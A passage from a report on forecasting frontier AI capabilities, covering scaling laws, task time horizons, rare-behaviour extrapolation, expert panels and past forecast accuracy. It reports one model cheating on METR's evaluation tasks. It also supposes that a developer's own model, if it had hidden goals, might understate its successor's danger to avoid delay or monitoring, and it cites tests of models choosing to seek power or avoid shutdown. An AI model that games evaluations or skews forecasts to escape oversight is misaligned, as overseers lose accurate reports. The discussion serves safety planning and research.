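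METR presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier record. On Epoch AI's public version of the index, whose numbers differ slightly from Anthropic's, OpenAI's best score rose from about 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro that December, while its models' loss barely changed. A forecast based on loss would have missed most of that 8-point gain, and one based on the new loss trend might now predict too large a gain.

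The same change in training can also raise scores on some tests more than on others. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI thinks this may be because reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such limits. A developer that plans to train its next model on long hacking exercises therefore can't assume that an average of other tests will show how much the model will improve at hacking.

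Companies have also adopted the same methods at different times. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, rather than because AI agents were speeding up its research. If so, a forecaster who expected Anthropic's progress to keep accelerating would overestimate its next models.

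Researchers can forecast some of post-training's effect. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how scores rise with reinforcement learning. The scores followed S-shaped curves, and the training method affected where they leveled off. The team successfully predicted the later results of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early results. Such a forecast would help a developer decide whether to continue post-training, but it comes too late to inform decisions about pretraining.

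Developers who make a forecast before pretraining have to estimate the effect of post-training separately. One approach that follows from this evidence is to fit a different curve from loss to score for each post-training method, though nobody has tested this as a complete method. The developer would apply the planned post-training to several small pretrained models, measure each model's gain, and extrapolate. The developer would still have to judge whether a larger model would gain more from the same training.

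### Why computation has become a poor predictor

A scaling law describes one way of training. If researchers find better data or a better design, the same computation produces a lower loss, and the old equation predicts too high a number. One can represent this by replacing C with g·C, where g is the improvement in efficiency:

L = E + A·(g·C)^(−α)

In the worked example, a run of 10²⁶ operations had a predicted loss of 0.60. If the developer becomes ten times as efficient before the run starts, g is 10 and the predicted loss falls to 0.57. On the invented hacking test, that raises the predicted pass rate from 62 to about 88 per cent, though the planned computation has not changed.

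Better data may account for more of these gains than better model designs do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the models by test scores because loss on one fixed text is hard to compare across models trained on different data. Their runs used about ten million times fewer operations than a run of 10²⁶, so the relative contributions could be different at the frontier.

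The amount of computation used in training can be a misleading guide to a model's capabilities. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. Kaplan attributes this to very rapid algorithmic progress, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. An outsider who predicted capability from the size of training runs would have had little reason to expect the gains of 2026. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the 10²⁶ threshold in laws such as California's to 10²⁵.

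Computation still matters, because developers use a great deal of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But forecasters can no longer predict much about a finished model from the total computation used in a single training run unless they also know how efficiently the developer used it.

The developer itself can manage part of this structural break by training new small models with its latest data and methods and fitting a new law before each large run. The old law's errors then no longer matter if the improvements work as well at a large scale as at a small one. But the new law only covers the methods the developer has when it makes the forecast. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

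The published curves also don't show which skills come with a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

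## Predicting when a dangerous capability will appear

A capability threshold usually concerns one harmful skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks. A developer can therefore correctly forecast pretraining loss or an average test score and still not know whether its next model will cross the threshold. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic plans to track several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

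Developers usually have little direct evidence about a harmful skill, because realistic tests are expensive to build and the models available before training may fail all of them. Suppose a model fails 60 attempts at a task. Its true success rate could still be almost 5 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail 60 times in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who could try a thousand times would succeed about 50 times.

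Researchers have tried several ways to get more out of weak or indirect evidence:

| Method | Input | Output | Main failure point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in a capability index | Past models' scores on many tests | A future model's general score | The harmful skill may not follow the general score |
| Trend in task length | Success on tasks that human experts have timed | Length of task a future model can finish | Too few very long tasks |
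| Precursor skills | Tests of skills that the dangerous one requires | Early warning | The list of required skills may be wrong |
| Fine-tuning small models | Weak models trained on the task itself | Pretraining loss at which the skill appears | Works only a short way ahead |
| Rare-behaviour extrapolation | Many answers to each test query | Risk across far more queries | Covers an existing model only |
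| Signals during training | Measurements inside the unfinished model | When the skill will form | Most dangerous skills have no known signal |

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast a capability index is to extend its past trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on its own index, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It extends that trend to forecast a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, but warns that slower growth in computation could reduce the rate and that the trend may already have changed.

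A trend line can fit one model release well and another badly. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its frontier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year on its version of the Epoch index. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that the next Opus model, 4.7, was only about one point above the line. Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model from the same spring, had already departed from the trend.

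Cotra reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At 13.6 points a year, the index would rise by about 7 points in six months. At 1.3 to 3 times that rate, it would rise by about 9 to 20 points.

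The forecaster still has to convert the general score into a score for the skill in question. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) did this in two steps. It used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, and then used that rating to predict the model's scores on tests of programming, AI research and hacking. The researchers chose this approach after checking six methods against the records of 38 models. Its weakness is that it assumes future models will have the same mix of skills as past models with similar ratings.

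Task length is closer to the danger, because a serious attack takes an expert many hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time human experts on each task and then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. One can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, h, is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore reveals little about whether a model can do one particular task.

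Forecasters usually assume that the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Going from a 2-hour horizon to a 16-hour one takes three doublings, so the new tasks alone would make the forecast date more than three months earlier.

Time horizons may also not double steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the trend while models were in this easier range could overestimate later progress.

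For cyberattacks, by contrast, extrapolating the trend gave too late a date. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of hacking task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt.

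AISI checked whether its February estimate of the doubling time depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A trend can fit past models well by this check and still break with the next release.

The best models are now too capable for many of the tests to measure well. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR could not give a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 if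 it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. A forecast record should therefore state how evaluators will score cheating.

### Early signs in weaker models

Even when no current model can carry out an attack, some may have some of the skills it requires. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model could not take the dangerous action. For example, a model that cannot tell when an attempted intrusion has failed is unlikely to get through an unfamiliar network.

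Testing a model for precursor skills is better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. If an attack requires a skill that the model performs successfully only 5 per cent of the time, the attack cannot succeed more often than that, unless the model can avoid needing the skill, perhaps by using a hacking tool that does the same job. But a model with every required skill may still fail to combine them. Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI, proposes that developers use precursors as triggers in their safety frameworks and report them to government institutes as soon as they find them. It has not measured how much warning precursors would give.

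Snell and colleagues made their forecasts by fine-tuning weaker models, which means training them further on the task in question. They took partly trained versions of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on different amounts of data, and described each set of scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is pretraining loss, B is the score a model gets by guessing, and A is how quickly the score rises after the bend. E is the loss at which the skill appears. With more fine-tuning data, E was higher, so weaker models could show the skill. The researchers modelled the change as

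E = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other terms come from fitting the curve. They then followed the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed. On four tests of knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, the prediction was within 0.1 of the actual loss.

None of these skills was dangerous, and the method only predicts when a model will succeed from a prompt alone. A developer that plans heavy post-training on programming should expect related hacking skills to appear sooner than the method predicts. Fine-tuning even a small model on attacks makes it more dangerous, so the developer needs separate containment for the experiment.

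### Rare behaviour across many queries

A finished model may behave safely in a thousand tests and still produce something dangerous when it answers billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating that risk before release. The method starts from the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer to a given query shows the harmful behaviour. Even a query the model almost always refuses may have a p slightly above zero.

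The danger comes mainly from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), because among the highest scores there is an approximately straight-line relationship:

log(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, and then solve for a much larger n:

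ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Suppose the fit gives a = −5 and b = −17.73 (invented values). The worst query in 100 has a p of about one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 about one in 6,000. The formula predicts about one in 245 for the worst query in 10,000 and 3 per cent for the worst in 100,000. A developer that tested only 1,000 queries might therefore mistakenly think the model is safe.

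Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

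The team also forecast how often a model given different instructions would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its own weights. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match how it would act.

Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent.

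The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues also went no further than a thousandfold increase in queries. The main limitation is that the method makes forecasts about a model that already exists. To use it before training, a developer would have to measure a and b for a series of earlier models and predict them for the next one. This extension is untested. It would still help with skills whose success rate is near zero, because developers could detect a small change in p long before an ordinary test recorded its first success.

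### Signals while the model is training

Once training starts, a developer can look for changes inside the model that precede a new skill. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. One of a model's components normally learns to attend to the previous token before the model can perform induction.

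Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language. When the component formed in each model predicted almost perfectly which models would learn induction first, with a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15 per cent of the run. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the skill was already emerging. Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, on new models of a different width and on a new language. The skill appeared within the forecast interval in all 10 cases with the different width and in 9 out of 10 with the new language.

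The rule failed when Howe deliberately tried to break it. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the component also formed in 10 models that could never learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for all 10. Howe eliminated the false alarms by also requiring an early change in the model's behaviour at the same time. Changing the learning rate or batch size also altered the warning time, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio. The skill appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the signal.

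Frontier models are much larger, and induction is a basic skill whose precursor researchers already knew. Howe also checked public models with up to a billion parameters, but could only confirm the order of events in them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widening gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, so few dangerous skills are likely to have a known precursor soon. A frontier developer also trains each model once, and has no comparable runs in which the skill could not form. Even if the method worked, it could only update the forecast made before training. However, a warning with 15 per cent of a run left would give a security team some time.

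### Panels of experts and prediction markets

People have to choose among these methods and decide how much to trust each. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how one forecaster did this for the time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. The forecaster suspected that recent progress was faster and raised the median to 24 hours, with a 60 per cent range of about 15 to 40. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, was already about 12 hours.

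A panel can draw on knowledge that no single forecaster has. Professional hackers or biologists know what a real attack requires, the developer's researchers know the training plan, and trained forecasters are used to putting probabilities on events. In the Delphi method, members first give their estimates and reasons separately, so that a senior colleague's opinion does not sway them. They then read one another's reasons, with names removed, and revise their estimates.

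The developer needs a rule for combining the panellists' answers, and the choice of rule can change the forecast a good deal. Suppose five panellists give chances of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 per cent that a model will cross a threshold. The mean is 19 per cent and the median is 10. Another common rule is to convert each probability into odds, take their geometric mean and convert back, which gives 12 per cent. The developer should fix the rule in advance. It should also find out why one panellist said 60 per cent, because that person may know about a new training method that the others don't.

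An internal prediction market combines employees' opinions through trading. They buy and sell a contract that pays £1 if, say, the finished model solves more than half of a hacking test. A price of 30 pence suggests a probability of about 30 per cent, and it can change as soon as a trader learns something new. Anonymous trading also lets junior staff disagree with their managers. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, and found that their forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25 per cent lower than those of the firms' experts, although Google's markets were too optimistic about the company.

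A market on dangerous capabilities would have further problems. Few employees would know enough to trade, and some could influence the test. If a high price could delay the run, staff who wanted to go ahead would have a reason to push the price down. The contract should be void if the developer cancels the run, so that the price reflects the risk if training goes ahead. A developer could try a panel and a market side by side, but no published comparison shows which would forecast dangerous capabilities better.

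### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now forecast general events about as well as professionals can. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. Developers can also afford to ask AI forecasters hundreds of questions about a planned training run, and to ask them again whenever the plan changes.

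Predicting scientific advances seems to be harder for AI models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the method behind an advance from four options 79 per cent of the time. It was right only 49 per cent of the time when asked whether a particular advance would happen, compared with the 57 per cent it would have scored by always answering no.

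The models' forecast dates for advances were also too late, by a median of between four months and more than two years. Their dates were more accurate for AI than for most other sciences, but still tended to be late. An AI system reached 83 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, in May 2026, and every model had predicted a later date. A developer that relied on such forecasts would tend to prepare its protections too late.

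The two results are less contradictory than they look because they come from different tests. Metaculus compares the ten best systems with professionals on questions about world events, whereas Wu and colleagues asked individual models about specific research findings, some of which differed only slightly from claims that came true. Letting the models search for older information helped but did not close the gap. In a smaller comparison on AI research, people were right 73 per cent of the time about whether an advance would happen, while GPT-4o, with the same evidence, was right 52.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is now very old, and even GPT-5.4 is well behind the best models of December 2026. Newer systems may do much better, but the Metaculus tie is not enough to show that they can predict a jump in hacking skill.

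A developer's most capable forecaster may be its current model, which would then be predicting the capabilities of its own successor. Since AI now does much of the research, this model may know the training plan in detail, but its role in the research also gives it some influence over the outcome. If it has hidden goals, it might understate the danger to avoid a delay or stricter monitoring. An honest model could also be biased, for example because its training rewarded answers that its developer liked. If the developer also uses the model to write the test of its successor's hacking ability, one blind spot could affect both the forecast and the test result.

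Several precautions seem sensible, though nobody has tested them for this purpose. The developer could have people record their forecasts before they see the AI's. It could use models from several companies or an older model of its own, and score each one on past training runs whose results the model has not seen. It could also ask each model the same question with and without a statement that a high answer would delay training. If a model's answers differed, the developer should not trust its forecast.

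### Gains from better elicitation

A forecast that correctly predicts a model's test score can still underestimate the danger, because people often learn to get more out of a model after its release. Pimpale and colleagues allowed for this by making two forecasts for the beginning of 2026. They expected agents with basic elicitation to solve 54 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and the best agents to solve 87 per cent. They warned that both figures might be too low because they had not accounted for models using more computation while answering.

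AISI's results show how much such computation can matter. When it measures trends, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest hacking tasks with this cap, and always solved all six without it. In larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks results would have kept improving with more.

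Further training can have a similar effect. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. A developer that tested only the first version would have underestimated the later version's capabilities.

One way to allow for these gains, offered here as a proposal, is to forecast two scores: the score in the planned test, which reviewers can check, and the highest score anyone is likely to get from the model within, say, a year of the test. To estimate the difference, the developer could retest its older models with the newest tools and see how much their scores rise.

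In the invented record for cyberattack capability, the median forecast was 54 per cent if the plan held, with a standard deviation of 11 points and a 7 per cent chance of reaching the higher threshold of 70. Suppose a year of better elicitation has typically added 8 points to older models' scores, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two sources of error are independent, the second forecast has a median of 62 and a standard deviation of √(121 + 25), or about 12. The chance of reaching 70 rises to 25 per cent.

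The developer can also use these figures after the test. A model that scores 56 per cent in June has roughly a 10 per cent chance of gaining, within a year, the 14 points it needs to reach the threshold. If the developer considers that too risky, it should apply the stronger protections at scores of 56 per cent and above, and retest the model whenever tools improve. The margin should be wider if someone might steal the weights, because thieves could fine-tune the model for attacks and keep trying for years.

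## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI models' test scores would rise. They have both overestimated and underestimated what AI would do outside tests. Nearly all the evidence comes from expert panels, surveys and forecasting tournaments, because developers have checked very few forecasts of their own models against results.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

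In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would reach on four standard tests, or benchmarks, by 30 June in each of the next four years. The best model at the time solved about 7 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but a Google model had reached 50.3 per cent by then, close to the 52 per cent they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent for the same date, and the best model scored 67.5 per cent.

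The forecasters had also given ranges, which were too narrow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt's finding that the results fell in "the far right tail" of what they had predicted. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, still expected too little progress. The forecasts were too high on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image models resist pictures altered to fool them. A developer could similarly underestimate its model's skill at attacks while overestimating its own safeguards.

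The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
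| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models tended to raise all four results in the table, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

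The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not clearly beat the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. Even so, the result gives developers a good reason to include a trend line as a comparison forecast.

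### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people took part. Most said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
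|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than the earlier ones. Two were almost exact, and the forecast for programming was too high. The largest error was on hacking, where scores rose by 47 points instead of the expected 27. Some forecasters had thought the test looked hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract, so their forecasts were about what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

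The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts implied one or two rises, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasters' probabilities were too low.

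The forecasters made large errors in both directions about AI's wider effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Tripling was at the high end of the growth many forecasters had in mind, and tripling Epoch AI's estimate would still have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

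### Opposite errors in biology

Forecasts about biology show most clearly why developers should forecast test scores and real-world effects separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

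The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. A safety team that relied on the panel's forecast of when that would happen would have planned for the lower risk for about five years too long.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts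 that 77 people made beforehand:

| Forecasters | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successful novices without AI and four with it, so the trial was too small to measure a modest benefit. But a 95 per cent interval for the AI group's success rate is about 1 to 13 per cent, far below the median forecast of 27 per cent. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's may help novices much more.

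The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the most about laboratory work. Superforecasters did best, but they had done worst on the 2022 AI benchmarks. They may tend to expect less change than experts do, which would make them more accurate than experts only when little changes. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

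OpenAI's higher rating for biological weapons does not establish how much AI helps novices, because a company may raise a rating as a precaution before anyone has measured what people can do with the model in a laboratory.

### How far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 described a leap in hacking ability. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

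A developer that had extended the trend would therefore have expected a model this good at hacking in about November. Epoch AI drew the trend line after the model appeared, so the comparison measures the error of a simple extrapolation. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's plans might have done better.

The size of the jump also depends on the version of the model. A version from partway through development was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger, and some people who doubted the jump had been looking at results for the earlier one. Developers should therefore record which version evaluators will test when they make a forecast.

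Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. The evidence on finding new ones is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Forecasts of how many flaws a model will find should state the budget they assume.

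### Forecasts for 2026

Progress in 2026 quickly overtook several forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters every month. In April and May it asked them to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' as 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' forecast will be too low if that figure rises by more than 18 minutes in the remaining seven months or more of the year.

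Good forecasters have made similar errors. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. By March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she considered her January software forecasts "much too conservative". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning. An earlier forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

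A forecaster can also misjudge how a test score relates to performance on other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes one example. Its author had expected that, when results were easy to check, AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests. The author now thinks the factor is about 20, and possibly more than 100. A perfect forecast of METR's measurement would not have corrected this mistake. Such a mistake could matter for cyberattacks, because an attacker can often tell at once whether an exploit has worked.

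### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the main example of a forecast that overestimated the pace of progress. In it, AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario's best model scored 85 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

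The grade depends on the method. The group averaged its results by category because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power. Without that step, the mean pace would have been 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. The group had also published a graph containing an error. Progress in the length of coding tasks was 66 per cent as fast as that graph showed, but 104 per cent as fast as the group's model implied.

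By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The group had by then stopped grading some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up. Its largest error, like that of the 2025 survey, was predicting too much growth in public concern about AI. It had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. METR's randomised trial of coding tools from that period found that open-source developers took longer when allowed to use AI.

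A scenario describes one possible future, which may differ from its authors' best guess. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expected superhuman programming in about 2030, two years later than the model behind the scenario predicted. The scenario's fast pace is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the errors in the surveys, where people said what they actually expected.

### How far to trust the pattern

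Forecasts of test scores have been too low more often than too high, but the known cases exaggerate the imbalance because people write about surprising misses, while accurate forecasts may get no attention. Unexpected events prompted both the Mythos comparison and Redwood's admission. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey are better evidence because their organisers fixed the questions beforehand and reported the good forecasts along with the bad.

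Judging forecasts before their deadlines pass also distorts measures of their accuracy. If a forecast says AI will gain a skill in 2030, forecasters could learn as early as 2026 that the date was too late, but they can't learn that it was too early until 2031. The forecasts about the virology test, for example, could only have been proved too late so far. Counting only settled cases would make even a well-calibrated group look too cautious.

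Most of the benchmark questions were also about the best score by any company's model. A breakthrough at one company can make such a forecast too low, even if every other company progresses as expected. A developer forecasting only its own next model will probably underestimate the score less often than these forecasters did.

Several of the results above depend on METR's measurements, so a flaw in one set of tasks could make several forecasts look wrong at once. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones but instead found that evaluators keep changing tests and procedures, and that much of the data comes from a few sources.

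The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Grading every forecast avoids selecting only the surprises. But the forecasts did not include probabilities, so readers cannot judge the 48 per cent success rate, which would be excellent for long shots and poor for near certainties.

Even with these caveats, forecasters do seem to have underestimated AI test scores. The underestimates recur in the surveys with fixed questions and among forecasters who already expected fast progress. The record for real-world effects is too mixed to justify adjusting forecasts up or down.

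### Developers' forecasts of their own models

No frontier developer appears to have published a forecast of its own model's dangerous capabilities before training and then scored it. OpenAI came closest with its predictions for GPT-4, but it published them together with the results, which lets a company show only the forecasts that proved accurate.

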